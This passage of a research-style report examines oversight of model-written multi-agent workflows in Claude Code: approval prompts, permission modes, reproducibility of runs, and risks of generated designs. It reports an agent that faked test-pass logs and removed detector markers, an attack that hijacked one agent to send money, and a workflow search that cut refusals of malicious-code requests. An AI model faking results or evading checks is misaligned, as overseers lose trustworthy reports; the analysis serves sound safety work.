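The script mostly consists of calls to a few functions. `agent()` starts one subagent with a given prompt. `pipeline()` does so for every entry in a list, and `parallel()` launches several agent tasks together and lets the script continue only when the last has finished. The first two stages of a script for the 40 route files might look like this, in simplified form:

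```javascript
const findings = await pipeline(args.files, file =>
  agent(`Read ${file} and report any page without a login check.`,
        { schema: FINDING }))

const flagged = findings.filter(f => f && f.missing)

const repairs = await pipeline(flagged, f =>
  agent(`Repair ${f.file}. The reader reported: ${f.problem}`))
```

`args.files` is the list of 40 files that the engineer supplies. The schema makes each reader return its finding as structured data rather than free text. The engineer can read all of the first prompt except the file name. The second prompt has a gap, `${f.problem}`, which the script fills with whatever the reader wrote.

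The middle line deserves the most attention because it can hide failed reads. If a reader fails permanently, for example because of a connection error, `agent()` returns an empty result and the filter drops it, so an unread file looks the same as a file with no problems. Anthropic's sample script, which also audits route files for missing login checks, ends with a similar filter. A careful reviewer could find this flaw in the code before the run and have the script list unread files separately. A prose summary would not show the flaw, and a diagram probably wouldn't either.

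#### When Claude Code asks for approval

Before a run, the command-line version can show the user the planned phases and offer to start, cancel or display the raw script. Whether this prompt appears at all depends on the permission mode, the setting that controls how much Claude Code may do without asking:

| Permission mode | When the approval prompt appears |
|---|---|
| Manual, or automatic acceptance of edits | Before every run, unless the user has switched it off for that workflow in that project |
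| Auto | At the first launch only, and never when the "ultracode" setting is on |
| Bypass permissions | Never |
| Non-interactive use, or use through Anthropic's developer kit | Never, though the session's general permission rules apply to the launch |

Users can permanently switch off the approval prompt only for workflows that have a name, such as saved ones, and not for a script that Claude has just written for the current task. In auto mode, however, the first "yes" covers all later launches, even though Claude may write a completely different script each time and the user has agreed to only one particular design. Anthropic's launch post, *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code*, recommends auto mode "for the best experience", so a user who follows this advice will normally see only the first plan. With ultracode on, Claude plans a workflow for every substantial task and the user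 doesn't see even the first prompt.

The subagents still follow the user's permission rules, and in auto mode an automatic classifier reviews their actions. The classifier doesn't treat the prompts in the script as requests from the user, so Claude can't authorize a risky action just by writing an instruction for it. But these checks apply to single actions, so the engineer wouldn't learn from them that the script ignores files nobody has read.

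#### Saved scripts and replay

Claude Code writes the script of every run to a file, which the user can open, edit, or compare line by line with the script of an earlier run. A user who likes a script can save it as a command and share it with everyone on the project, which turns it into a frozen design.

The runtime also forbids the script from reading the clock or generating random numbers. Either could make the script branch differently on each run for reasons not visible in its text. Because the script can do neither, differences between two runs of the same script on the same input come almost entirely from the agents.

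Anthropic imposed this ban so that an interrupted run can continue. On a relaunch, the runtime goes through the agents in the order they first started and reuses each saved result until it reaches an agent that failed or whose prompt has changed. It then reruns that agent and every later one, including those that had already finished. If agents A, B, C and D started in that order and only B failed, the runtime reuses A's result and reruns the other three. An engineer who edits the script and relaunches it may therefore get a result that combines output from the old and new versions. Replay normally works only within the same session, and because it retrieves old results, it doesn't show that the agents would produce them again.

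#### Limits that don't depend on the script

A workflow can start at most 1,000 agents in total and, by default, 16 at once. `pipeline()` and `parallel()` reject lists of more than 4,096 items. The runtime enforces these limits whatever Claude writes. The size setting only advises Claude how many agents to aim for (fewer than ten by default on most plans), and a request for a larger job overrides it. Claude Code also displays a warning when a run exceeds 25 agents or a projected 1.5 million tokens, but the warning doesn't stop the run.

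The script can't directly access files or the command line, and it can't load other software. Only the agents can read or edit files or run commands. This makes the script easier to review, because no line of it can delete a file by itself. But nearly everything that could go wrong happens in the agents' work, and the script contains only the prompts for that work.

#### Orchestration without a plan

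Claude can also coordinate agents turn by turn. It starts a subagent, reads the result and decides what to do next. In a related feature, a lead agent assigns work to a few long-running agents in the same way. A reviewer can read the instructions and the worker definitions, but no complete plan exists until the last turn ends. The same is true of the eight self-organizing agents in the running example.

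One advantage of turn-by-turn work is that a person watching can step in after a surprising result, before Claude decides on the next step. Once a workflow has started, it takes no instructions from the user except answers to the agents' permission requests. Anthropic suggests that users who want to approve each stage run the stages as separate workflows.

### What the reviewer of the 40 files can know

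An engineer who reads the whole script for the login repairs, including the stage in which two agents check each repair, can answer some questions fully and others only in part:

| Question | Known before the run | Settled only during the run |
|---|---|---|
| How many agents will there be? | 40 readers and three more for each flagged file, so at most 160 | How many files the readers flag |
| What are the readers' instructions? | The full text | Which pages the readers judge to be unprotected |
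| What are the repairers' instructions? | The fixed part of the text | The reader's report, which the script inserts |
| When does the team accept a repair? | When both checkers approve it | Whether the checkers notice a bad repair |
| Which agents can edit files? | Only partly, because the user's permission rules lie outside the script | Which requests a person or the classifier approves |
| Will the login page stay open? | Whether the prompts mention it | Whether every agent follows the instruction |

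The engineer can get some of these answers earlier by splitting the job into two workflows. The first contains only the 40 readers and ends with a list of flagged files. The engineer sees that the login page was flagged by mistake and removes it from the list. If 12 files remain, the second workflow will have exactly 36 agents, and the engineer can read the reports that will go into the repairers' prompts. The work has to pause for this review, but the mistake with the login page is easiest to correct at this point, before the repairers start.

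### Checks that a program can make

A program can check every design, including those nobody has time to read. *MANTA* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) limits what the designer model may write. For each task, the model returns a few lines of structured data specifying one of five arrangements (a single agent, a star, a chain, a debate or a vote), the number of agents, and any verifier or subgroups. Ordinary code with fixed rules expands this into a complete team. The code checks that each agent belongs to a proper group, that the groups don't form a circle, that the roles and arrangements are legal, and that the team starts with no more than five agents. If the plan is invalid, the code replaces it with a standard one, either a coordinator with workers or a single agent.

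MANTA's team can still change during the run. After the first round of work, another model checks for problems, such as two agents making the same change. The designer can then propose one repair with up to three operations, and the code checks the repair in the same way before any new agent starts. So an overseer can't know the final structure in advance, but can be sure the team will never have more than ten agents.

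A team whose design passes these checks can still give a wrong answer. Huang and colleagues ran MANTA 450 times on five benchmarks, with structures that the code had accepted, and 117 of the answers were wrong. The check of the first round's work was somewhat informative, as 83.2 percent of runs without a warning were correct, compared with 62.5 percent of runs with one. But 42 of the wrong answers came from runs without a warning, often because the agents had reasoned badly without any visible fault in how they worked together.

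MermaidFlow, for its part, checks the connections between agents. Each box in its graph has an input type and an output type, and an arrow from agent *u* to agent *v* is legal only if the two fit:

T_out(u) = T_in(v)

In the login example, a reader turns a file into a finding, a repairer turns a finding into an edit, and a checker turns an edit into a verdict. The program would reject a graph that sends findings straight to a checker. When the designer model changes a graph, for instance by inserting an agent between two others, it may use only operations that keep all the types matched, so every new version remains valid. MermaidFlow calls this "safety-constrained", meaning that the workflow is well formed. A team with a well-formed workflow can still lock every user out of the website.

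Testing the agents' behaviour in advance requires guessing what they will do. *Meta-Agent* (Xu and Tai, 2026) uses another language model, the verifier, to make this guess. The verifier simulates each newly generated agent on sample inputs and compares the simulated output with a written contract for that agent. If the output breaks the contract, the system regenerates the faulty part before the run. This can catch a prompt that obviously leads to the wrong kind of answer, but the verifier is itself a language model and may misjudge the prompt.

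Ren, He and colleagues (2026), in *OrchBench*, replace the agents with arithmetic. The designer model receives a job that is already divided into subtasks, together with a map of which subtask needs results from which. It writes a script that assigns the subtasks to agents and determines how much of each result to pass on. A simulator then calculates the consequences. A subtask *v* can start only when its agent *a* is free and all the subtasks it depends on have finished:

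start(v) = max(free(a), latest finish among the subtasks that v needs)

If the script fails to pass on a result that another agent needs, the simulator halves the quality of that result. It also lowers the quality when an agent has to compress its notes to fit them into memory. The final score is the average of three numbers between 0 and 1, for quality, speed and economy. In the login example, the simulator would detect that a script failed to give a repairer the reader's report, but it couldn't detect an error in the report itself.

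Ren and colleagues compared their simulated scores with the quality of real Claude Code runs and found a correlation of 0.816, where 1 would be a perfect match. The simulation used only 1.3 percent of the tokens. However, the correlation is based on six models and is barely statistically significant (p = 0.047). Without one of the six, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Mini, it falls to 0.421. The correlations for time and token use were negative, so there is no good evidence yet that the simulator can forecast how much time or how many tokens a run will take. The simulator also requires the complete list of subtasks in advance. For the route files, the engineer would have to guess how many need repair and simulate several cases.

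### Do people read what they approve?

All of this assumes that somebody reads the script when Claude Code offers it. The best evidence on whether people do comes from research on requests to approve single actions, such as running a command. Much of it concerns approval fatigue, the tendency to pay less attention as requests pile up. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 percent said they skim them and 20.6 percent said they approve by default. A third had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their own diligence, so the share who read requests carefully is probably lower than reported.

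Salerno and colleagues also cite a report that Claude Code users approve 93 percent of permission requests. That rate alone doesn't show that users are inattentive, since most requests may well deserve approval. Showing inattention would require a count of the bad requests that users approved.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, made such a count. In her experiment, 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated day on which an agent took 18 actions, seven of them beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action, another left the decisions to a model, and the third chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each category of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

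The people with rules blocked the least overreach, 20.1 percentage points less than the group that approved each action and 14.5 points less than the model. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them during the day, and a person had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through. Fatigue is an unlikely explanation, because they saw an average of 10.9 prompts, compared with 18 for the group that approved each action. They may have said yes because each action looked reasonable by itself. The three set-ups differed in several ways, so the experiment can't isolate the cause.

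Professional habits don't seem to solve the problem. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and asked about seven types of action, such as reading secret files and changing production settings. They found that 64 percent often approved at least one type without close review. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, the share was 61 percent, which isn't significantly different from the 67 percent among the rest. Developers who gave agents more freedom in planning and architecture were also more likely to approve actions of all seven types without close review, and letting a model design the team gives it a lot of that freedom. The survey can't show causation, but it doesn't support the hope that people who delegate the plan will compensate by watching the actions.

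The content of an approval request also matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of incidents in which agents damaged or exposed files. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt was uninformative. In one case, the agent asked for permission to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but can execute anything in that file. Incident reports can't be used to estimate how often such prompts do no harm, but they show that even an attentive user may be given no useful information about what they are approving.

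*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), which compares five commercial agents, describes the usual choice as one between a stream of prompts and an automatic reviewer over which users have little control. Approving a whole plan avoids this choice by replacing many small decisions with one larger one. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) rates plans and diffs as the most informative things current products show users, and single-line commands as the least. Consistent with this, Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected diffs were less likely to wave through four of the riskier types of action, including destructive commands.

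None of these studies tested whether people can find a fault in a generated orchestration script, such as the filter that drops unread files. Engineers might do well at it, since the script is short and they read code for a living. But if a designer model writes a new script for every request, comparing it with the last one may not help much. The RobustFlow experiments showed that workflows can differ even when the request doesn't, so a diff can be full of changes that don't matter. With a frozen design, engineers read the whole script carefully once and then review only deliberate changes. If their company repairs login checks every month, this seems a much more realistic demand on their attention than having to review a new script each time before clicking "Yes, run it".

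## Repeating a run

Engineers who save a generated script know which team will run later, but not whether that team will do the same thing again. An auditor who wants to check an earlier run by repeating it first has to decide what the two runs should have in common.

### Four levels of agreement

Two runs of the same task can agree at four levels:

| Level | What matches | Example from the login repairs |
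|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Every message and answer, word for word | The reader of file 23 reports the problem in exactly the same words |
| Same structure | The agents, their roles and their connections | Both runs use 40 readers, 12 repairers and 24 checkers |
| Same actions | The tool calls and their contents | Both runs make the same edits to the same 12 files |
| Same result | The outcome the user cares about | Both runs protect the same pages and leave the login page open |

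Runs can match at one level and differ at another. The fixed three-role team and the 76 generated agents might protect the same pages despite their different structures, and either team might edit the files differently if run again.

An agent can get the same result each time it repeats a task, even when its actions differ widely. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Order*, gave agents 50 tasks in a simulated medical record system, such as ordering a test or a referral, and repeated each task five times with the same input. With the larger of two small models, at a temperature of 0.7, the agent placed at least one order in 43 of the tasks, and its orders differed between runs in all 43. In 26 of them, it placed an order in some runs and none in others. Yet in 22 of the 43, all five runs failed. The model passed only 18 percent of its runs, and no agent passed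 all five runs of a task while changing what it ordered. These results are good evidence that an agent can fail a task in several ways and get the same score each time, but they provide little evidence about agents that usually succeed.

Someone has to decide which differences count at every level of comparison except identical text. Two of the medical runs might order the same procedure under the same code, but one might call it an "Orthopaedic surgical referral" and the other an "Orthopedic surgery referral". Bellibatlu and colleagues ignored these labels when comparing the clinical content of orders and found differences in 28 of the 43 tasks. Counting the labels would have raised the number to 33.

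*DynaFlow* (2026) describes the structure of model-written programs by features that include the number of agents and the dependency pattern, such as a chain or a "fan-out" in which several agents use one agent's result. Two runs can match on one feature and differ on another. The saved login script starts 76 agents if the readers flag 12 files and 79 if they flag 13, but the pattern of reading, repairing and checking stays the same. What the auditor wants to know determines whether those two runs count as having the same structure.

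### Why runs differ

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives each possible token a probability, and the program running the model picks one at random according to those probabilities. At a temperature of zero, the program always picks the most likely token instead. Agents in a team read what others have written, so one different word early in a run can change much of what follows.

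Even at temperature zero, the server can affect a run's output. Providers usually process several users' requests together in a batch, and the make-up of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The order can change the sum because computers round. A machine that kept only three significant digits would calculate (1000 + 4) + 4 as 1000, since it would round 1004 down each time, but 1000 + (4 + 4) as 1010. Real hardware is far more precise, so the differences are tiny, but they can decide which token the program picks when two are almost equally likely.

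Bellibatlu and colleagues sent the same prompt 20 times in each of 12 set-ups on their own computer, all at temperature zero. The 20 answers were identical in every set-up when the server handled one request at a time, but four set-ups produced two or three different answers when it handled other requests at the same time. The differences were mild. For example, three answers about a deteriorating patient worded the case differently but recommended the same action.

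Two of the four set-ups that varied had a fixed seed, the starting number for the random draws. Fixing the seed can make the draws repeat, but it doesn't affect the rounding. It can also mislead someone who wants to know how much an agent varies, because on a server that handles one request at a time, five runs with the same seed are effectively the same run.

Providers can also change the model behind a name. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, Liu (2026) could use two OpenAI models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, only under undated names. OpenAI might therefore have updated them between experiments, so Liu repeated the control runs alongside the later experiment. On data that contained no pattern, Sol claimed to find one in 16 percent of cases in the original runs and 20 percent in the repeated runs, while Terra did so in 44 percent and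 then 41 percent. These results show no sign of a large change. Still, a company that saves its script but refers to its models by undated names can't be sure that a later run will use the same models.

Tools and data also change between runs. A web search may return new pages, and a colleague may edit one of the route files. The team's own work changes the files too. If an engineer restarts the login repairs without restoring the original files, the readers will find few missing checks, so the second run will look quite different even if every agent behaves consistently.

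### Measuring the similarity of tool calls

Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, compared the order in which an agent used its tools in repeated runs. For two runs *j* and *k*, with tool sequences s_j and s_k, the similarity is:

sim(j, k) = 1 − d(s_j, s_k) / max(|s_j|, |s_k|)

Here d is the edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one sequence into the other. The formula divides it by the length of the longer sequence. Tool-sequence similarity (TSS) is the average over all pairs of *N* runs:

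TSS = [2 / (N(N − 1))] × Σ sim(j, k), summed over all pairs j < k

Suppose an agent searches, reads and sends an email in two runs, but skips the reading in a third. The first two runs match, so their similarity is 1. Each of them differs from the third by one deletion, and the longer sequence has three calls, so the other two similarities are 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. The score is (1 + 2/3 + 2/3)/3 = 0.78.

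A second measure, argument consistency, compares what the agent entered into the tools. For two calls at the same step, it is the number of entries they share divided by the number of distinct entries across both. Two emails with the same address but different texts share one of three distinct entries (one address and two texts), so they score 1/3. Any difference in wording counts as a disagreement, even if the two emails mean the same thing.

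Yagubyan tested six models on 19 office tasks, such as finding a contact and scheduling a meeting. Each model did each task ten times at a temperature of 1.0, which produced 1,140 traces. Tool-sequence similarity averaged 0.87 and argument consistency 0.69, so the agents mostly used the same tools in the same order but varied the arguments more. Fewer than 5 percent of the final answers matched word for word. Argument consistency was 0.52 for vague requests, such as "Get me ready for the investor call", and 0.72 for clearer ones.

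Agents that used their tools more consistently were also more often correct. Yagubyan found that combinations of model and task with a tool-sequence similarity of at least 0.90 had a success rate of 90.2 percent, compared with 61.2 percent for the rest. Argument consistency had no significant relationship with success. Yagubyan suggests comparing an agent's first two tool calls with a reference run, because 60 percent of the differences between runs began there. But even the hard tasks took an average of only three calls, so there was little room for differences to begin later. In a long repair job, a monitor that checked only the first two steps might miss a much larger share of the differences.

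The link between consistency and correctness also depends on task difficulty. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) analyzes 8,000 runs of four models and finds that the average number of different action sequences per task ranged from 2.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.2 for Llama 3.1 70B. Overall, the models were more often correct on tasks they handled consistently. On the hardest tasks, this relationship reversed for three of the four models under one scoring method. A model that misunderstands a difficult question may well make the same mistake each time, so an overseer shouldn't take agreement between runs as evidence that the answer is right.

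### Newer models and whole teams

Yagubyan's experiment tested single agents that used models from 2024 and 2025 and simulated tools that always gave the same reply to the same call. Yagubyan warns that real tools may make agents less consistent. Adding agents creates more places where runs can diverge, although a team can also catch some of the differences, for example if a checker rejects an unusual repair.

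Liu's experiment used newer models, again as single agents. Each agent received 700 months of simulated investment returns and eight possible predictors, and had to say whether it could forecast later returns better than the historical average. Liu ran 40 of these data sets three times each. With Claude Opus 5.5, Sol and Terra, all three conclusions matched in 70 to 85 percent of cases, depending on the model and on whether the data contained a real pattern. Two runs on the same data disagreed 12 percent of the time for Opus, 15 percent for Sol and 20 percent for Terra. That is a lot of disagreement for a yes-or-no question, even if weak patterns in noisy data are unusually hard to judge.

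Teams with a fixed structure also vary between runs. Azevedo, Lima and Faria (2026), in *ARIA*, built a team that tests the screens of a car's infotainment system. One agent chooses the next action, another finds the right button, a third checks the choice before the system taps the screen, and a fourth judges what happened. They ran six tests five times each with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Of the 30 runs, 25 gave the most common result for their test. Short tests gave the same result every time. The test with the most steps, switching on a Wi-Fi access point, passed once, reported a fault twice and broke off twice.

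Azevedo and colleagues write that all runs of a test that reached a verdict reached the same one. The Wi-Fi test contradicts this, with one pass and two fault reports. Their claim is consistent with the other two cases where a run departed from the usual result, because those runs stopped without a verdict.

Khurana (2026), in *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents*, provides the most relevant figures for generated teams. In that system, three permanent agents plan and supervise the work, and create temporary agents for each task, which write and run the code. Khurana ran the same 100 database questions three times with each of three models, using temperature zero, and fixed seeds where the provider supported them:

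| Model | Questions passed in each run | Questions passed in some runs but not others |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 56, 51, 50 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-3.2 | 60, 60, 64 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68, 70, 70 | 7 |

Overall pass rates were fairly stable between runs, but many individual results switched between pass and fail. DeepSeek's first two runs had 60 passes each, yet the number of passes changed in seven of the eight question categories. One run was therefore enough for a rough estimate of the pass rate, but not for judging whether the system could reliably answer a particular question.

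Khurana calls the remaining questions "deterministic", but the test compared only passes and fails. The system may have failed a question three times with three different programs. It could also have created different agents each time, and the table does not show how much of the flipping this caused.

Such studies must also be compared with care because the number of repeats affects some scores. An agent run ten times has more chances to differ at least once than one run five times. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore also report the share of run pairs that disagree, which doesn't automatically grow with the number of runs. For the larger model, this share was 0.33 near temperature zero and 0.78 at temperature 0.7.

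### Variation from the design and from its execution

A generated team can produce a different result because the designer model wrote a different team, or because the agents in the same team worked differently. An invented example shows how to separate the two. Suppose a designer model chooses structure A for 70 percent of runs and structure B for the other 30 percent. A succeeds 90 percent of the time and B 60 percent. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average result is:

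0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.81

The variance, which measures how much the results spread around this average, is 0.81 × 0.19 = 0.154. It has two parts:

- Choice of structure: 0.7 × (0.9 − 0.81)² + 0.3 × (0.6 − 0.81)² = 0.019
- Execution: 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.135

Only about 12 percent of the variance comes from the choice of structure. Yet two runs would have different structures 42 percent of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), so an engineer who read every design would see frequent changes that had a fairly small effect on the results. If A always succeeded and B always failed, however, all the variance would come from the choice of structure.

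Freezing the design removes the variance that comes from choosing between structures, but the remaining variance depends on the design. It falls to 0.09 if engineers freeze A but rises to 0.24 if they freeze B, because B's results are close to a coin toss. Engineers should therefore run a design several times before saving it, since one good result could easily have come from B.

In the login example, freezing the script preserves everything the engineer could read in it before the run, but the agents' findings and repairs can still differ. The models, tools and files can also change. The eight self-organizing agents leave even less to freeze, because they will choose their roles again.

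Results can change greatly between runs even when the design is fixed. In Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026), *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, a model writes a workflow as text that specifies each agent's role, instructions and expected output, and the order of the calls. They ran the same workflow twice with the same prompt and the same recorded seed. One run won all six of its judgments, and the other lost all six. As Lee and colleagues caution, two runs can't establish how reliable a workflow is. Their training method uses such differences by running each selected workflow several times and learning from the best attempts.

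Measuring both parts of the variance in a real system would require having a designer model produce many designs from the same request, then running each design many times. No published study appears to have measured even the first part, which is how much the structure of generated teams varies over many identical runs. Khurana repeated whole runs but didn't compare the teams. RobustFlow found that workflows changed even when the request stayed the same, but it mainly tested the effect of rewording requests.

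Nobody can yet tell an overseer how often a designer model will write the same team again. Nair, Wu and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring this in *Joint Workflow and Prompt Optimization for User Behavior Simulation*. Their system, SWORD, searches for a good team of two to eight agents drawn from eight standard roles, such as Planner and Critic. When they repeated the search with different seeds, it chose different agents and put them in a different order, more so on one of their two prediction tasks than on the other. But they changed the seed deliberately and compared only a few searches.

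### Regenerating, rerunning and replaying

"Running it again" can mean three different things, and each answers a different question for an auditor:

| | What stays the same | What happens again | Question for the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Regenerating a design** | The request and the designer model | The designer model writes a team, which may then run | Would the model write a similar team for this request? |
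| **Rerunning a frozen design** | The saved design | The agents do the work | How often does this team behave in this way? |
| **Replaying recorded results** | The design and the agents' recorded outputs | Ordinary code processes the recorded outputs | Do these outputs lead to the reported result? |

Suppose last month's login repairs locked every user out. A replay can show which reader flagged the login page, which repairer added the check and that both checkers approved it, but not whether the same team would usually make this mistake. To find that out, the auditor has to restore the original files in an isolated copy of the application and rerun the saved script. If the company generates a new script every month, the auditor should also regenerate the design several times to see how often the designer model omits the exception for the login page.

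Rare faults can take many reruns to reproduce. If a team locks users out in 5 percent of its runs, there is a 36 percent chance that none of 20 reruns will show the fault (0.95²⁰ = 0.36). It would take 59 reruns to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it. A successful rerun therefore doesn't prove that the log of the original failure is wrong.

Liu's study distinguishes replaying a run from rerunning it. Readers can check the calculations with the accompanying scripts, which rebuild the tables from saved records without calling the models again. To find out whether the agents would reach the same conclusions, readers would need to do new runs, either through the companies' paid services or on their own hardware.

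Recorded actions can also be replayed in a changed environment. Azevedo and colleagues' system can repeat taps on a newer version of the car's software, after which an agent judges the final screen. A different outcome suggests that the software has changed. They call this deterministic, which is true of the taps but not necessarily of the agent's judgment. Claude Code combines replaying and rerunning when it relaunches an interrupted workflow.

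Khurana's system saves its agents' decisions, a timed record of events and the finished data pipeline, which Khurana says "ensures full reproducibility". An auditor can use the record to follow what happened, and can run the saved pipeline on the same data without asking the agents to write it again. But neither check shows that the system would write a working pipeline if asked the same question again.

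## Risks of running designs that a model wrote

An overseer who wants to know how a generated team behaves has to run it at some point, and the run can do harm in three ways. The code that the designer model wrote may be destructive, for example if the script for the login repairs deletes source files that it wrongly treats as temporary. The design may give agents more access than they need, such as permission to edit for all 40 readers. Even if the code and permissions are fine, the way the agents work together may make the team less safe than a single agent. Ordinary security measures help a good deal with the first two problems but do little about the third, which is also the hardest to notice.

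### Destructive code

A designer model can write dangerous code even when nobody asks for it. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave agents 25 pairs of tasks. In the first task of each pair, the agent could write a small tool for a harmless job, such as unpacking an archive. In the second, it could reuse the tool where a security flaw would matter, such as on an archive that somebody had tampered with. Across eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, a judge model rated an average of 65.5 percent of the second runs unsafe. The tool had a flaw in 34.5 percent of runs, and in another 31 percent the agent used a sound tool without a necessary check. A person who inspected only the tool's code would therefore have missed nearly half of the problems. Shao and colleagues built the tasks around known types of vulnerability, so the rate in everyday work is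 probably lower.

The models rarely detected harmful code in other people's software either. Shao and colleagues hid such code in copies of eight popular projects and asked six models to package them as tools. The most cautious model refused 7.3 percent of the time. When the researchers told it to refuse any project it found unsafe, it refused 69 percent of the time.

The main defence is to run the code in a sandbox, a closed-off environment without access to anything valuable. If the script empties the wrong folder there, the company loses only a copy. But the sandbox doesn't protect against flaws in the repaired files, which the engineers want to use outside it. Isolation is also hard to maintain when the job requires contact with the outside world, such as sending emails or changing a live database.

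Limits on running time, memory, network traffic and the number of agents stop a faulty loop from starting new agents indefinitely, but not a single delete command, which takes a fraction of a second. Reading the script before running it may catch that command, but not a danger that arises only during the run. Automated searches such as ADAS run their candidate programs without anyone reading them first.

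Shao and colleagues' checklist for agents that change themselves includes sandboxes, caps, automatic security scans, a log that nobody can alter, a tested way to return to an earlier version, and human approval for high-stakes actions. They call these measures necessary but not sufficient.

### Designs that can tamper with the evidence

Some systems let the model rewrite its own harness, meaning the prompts, tools and code around it. The harness often contains the safety restrictions and sometimes the tests. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) calls this a severe threat to the validity of evaluations.

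The best-known case is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 coding agent that repeatedly rewrote its own code and kept the versions that scored well. Its developers reported that it had produced a log showing passes for tests it never ran. When they set it the goal of fabricating less, one version removed the markers that their detector relied on, which made the problem appear solved. A sandbox does not protect against a false log, because people read the log outside the sandbox and act on it.

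*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) sensibly puts every safeguard where the agent can't edit it. A fixed program runs the agent, a check rejects any edit outside the harness, and a scan searches the test runs for signs of cheating. The paper also recommends that people review the evolved code before using it. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) suggests adding safety tests that each new version must pass before it becomes the next designer, though this only works if the agent can't edit those tests either.

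### Agents with too much access

Under the principle of least privilege, each agent gets only the access its job requires. The 40 readers can read files but not change them, and each repairer can edit only one file. The company has to enforce these limits, like the others, outside the script that the designer model writes.

These limits stop a confused reader agent from damaging a file, but they don't stop a repairer agent from making bad or malicious edits, because it needs permission to edit. They also don't restrict what agents tell each other to do, so a planner without any dangerous tools can still send instructions to agents that have them.

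*MaMa* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2026) measured how much danger remains in small agent teams built with least privilege and tool filters. An attacking model overwrote one agent's instructions, and a judge model rated the safety of each run from 1 to 5, with 5 the safest. In the personal-assistant setting, the average fell from 4.31 to 1.53. One compromised agent sent enormous sums of money to a bank account. These averages cover the five most damaging of 25 attacks, so they indicate what a determined attacker could achieve rather than the effect of an ordinary mistake.

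### AFlow's search over workflows

An unsafe structure can appear even if nobody attacks the team and every agent has suitable permissions. The clearest example comes from AFlow, so it helps to know how AFlow finds its designs. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AFlow*, adapted Monte Carlo tree search, a method that explores a tree of options and spends more effort on the promising branches. Each point in AFlow's tree is a complete workflow. The search goes as follows:

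1. AFlow starts with an almost empty workflow, a single call to a language model. It runs this five times on a set of practice problems and keeps the problems on which the scores vary most.
2. It selects one workflow from the best so far and the original template.
3. The designer model reads which changes to that workflow helped or hurt in the past, and makes a new one. It might add a step or rewrite a prompt.
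4. AFlow runs the new workflow five times on the practice problems and averages the scores.
5. It records the result with the parent workflow, and returns to the second step until the scores stop improving or it reaches the maximum number of rounds.

The probability of selecting workflow *i* out of *n* candidates depends on its score s_i and the highest score s_max:

P(i) = λ × (1/n) + (1 − λ) × exp(α(s_i − s_max)) / Σ_j exp(α(s_j − s_max))

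With λ set to 0.2, a fifth of the probability is split equally among all candidates, and the rest favours those with high scores. The equal share keeps the search from getting stuck on one early success.

People give AFlow some ready-made steps, including one that reviews and revises an answer, one that runs tests, and an ensemble step that compares several answers and picks one. On school mathematics problems, AFlow also arrived at ensemble-like structures without being given the ensemble step. Its workflows averaged 80.3 across six benchmarks, compared with 76.0 for the best hand-designed method.

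All of these scores measure task performance. The search can't detect whether a change makes the team more willing to write malicious software, because the practice problems include no requests for it.

### The misevolution experiment

Shao and colleagues tested whether a search of this kind can make a team less safe by accident. They call this effect misevolution. They ran AFlow with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model from 2024. The search started from a workflow with a single step that generates an answer, and ran for 20 iterations on HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems. They then gave the original workflow and the one with the best HumanEval score the same 160 requests for malicious software from the RedCode-Gen benchmark.

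| Response to the harmful requests | Before the search | After the search |
|---|---:|---:|
| Refused | 36.3% | 5.6% |
| Produced the harmful code | 54.4% | 83.1% |

If each request counts once, refusals fell from 58 to 9 and harmful completions rose from 87 to 133, even though the model's weights had not changed and nobody had asked for a less careful team.

The new workflow looked harmless. It generated three answers independently, and an ensemble step chose one. Shao and colleagues found that this step could favour a more detailed answer even when it was more dangerous. In one case, it selected code that would communicate with an attacker's server over code that only printed messages simulating that communication.

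A refusal is short and contains no solution, so it will hardly ever win such a comparison. A rough calculation suggests how much this could matter. If each of three attempts refused independently with a probability of 0.363, and the ensemble step always passed over a refusal when it had an alternative, the whole team would refuse only when all three attempts did:

0.363³ = 0.048

That is close to the 5.6 percent in the experiment, but the match may be partly luck. Three attempts by the same model at a low temperature tend to agree, which would leave more refusals than this.

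The same thing could happen in the login example. Suppose a designer model tries to make the team more reliable by starting three repairers for each flagged file and adding a step that picks the most thorough repair. When a reader flags the login page by mistake, one repairer may realize this and leave the page alone. The other two add a check, and the selection step discards the one correct answer because their repairs look more complete.

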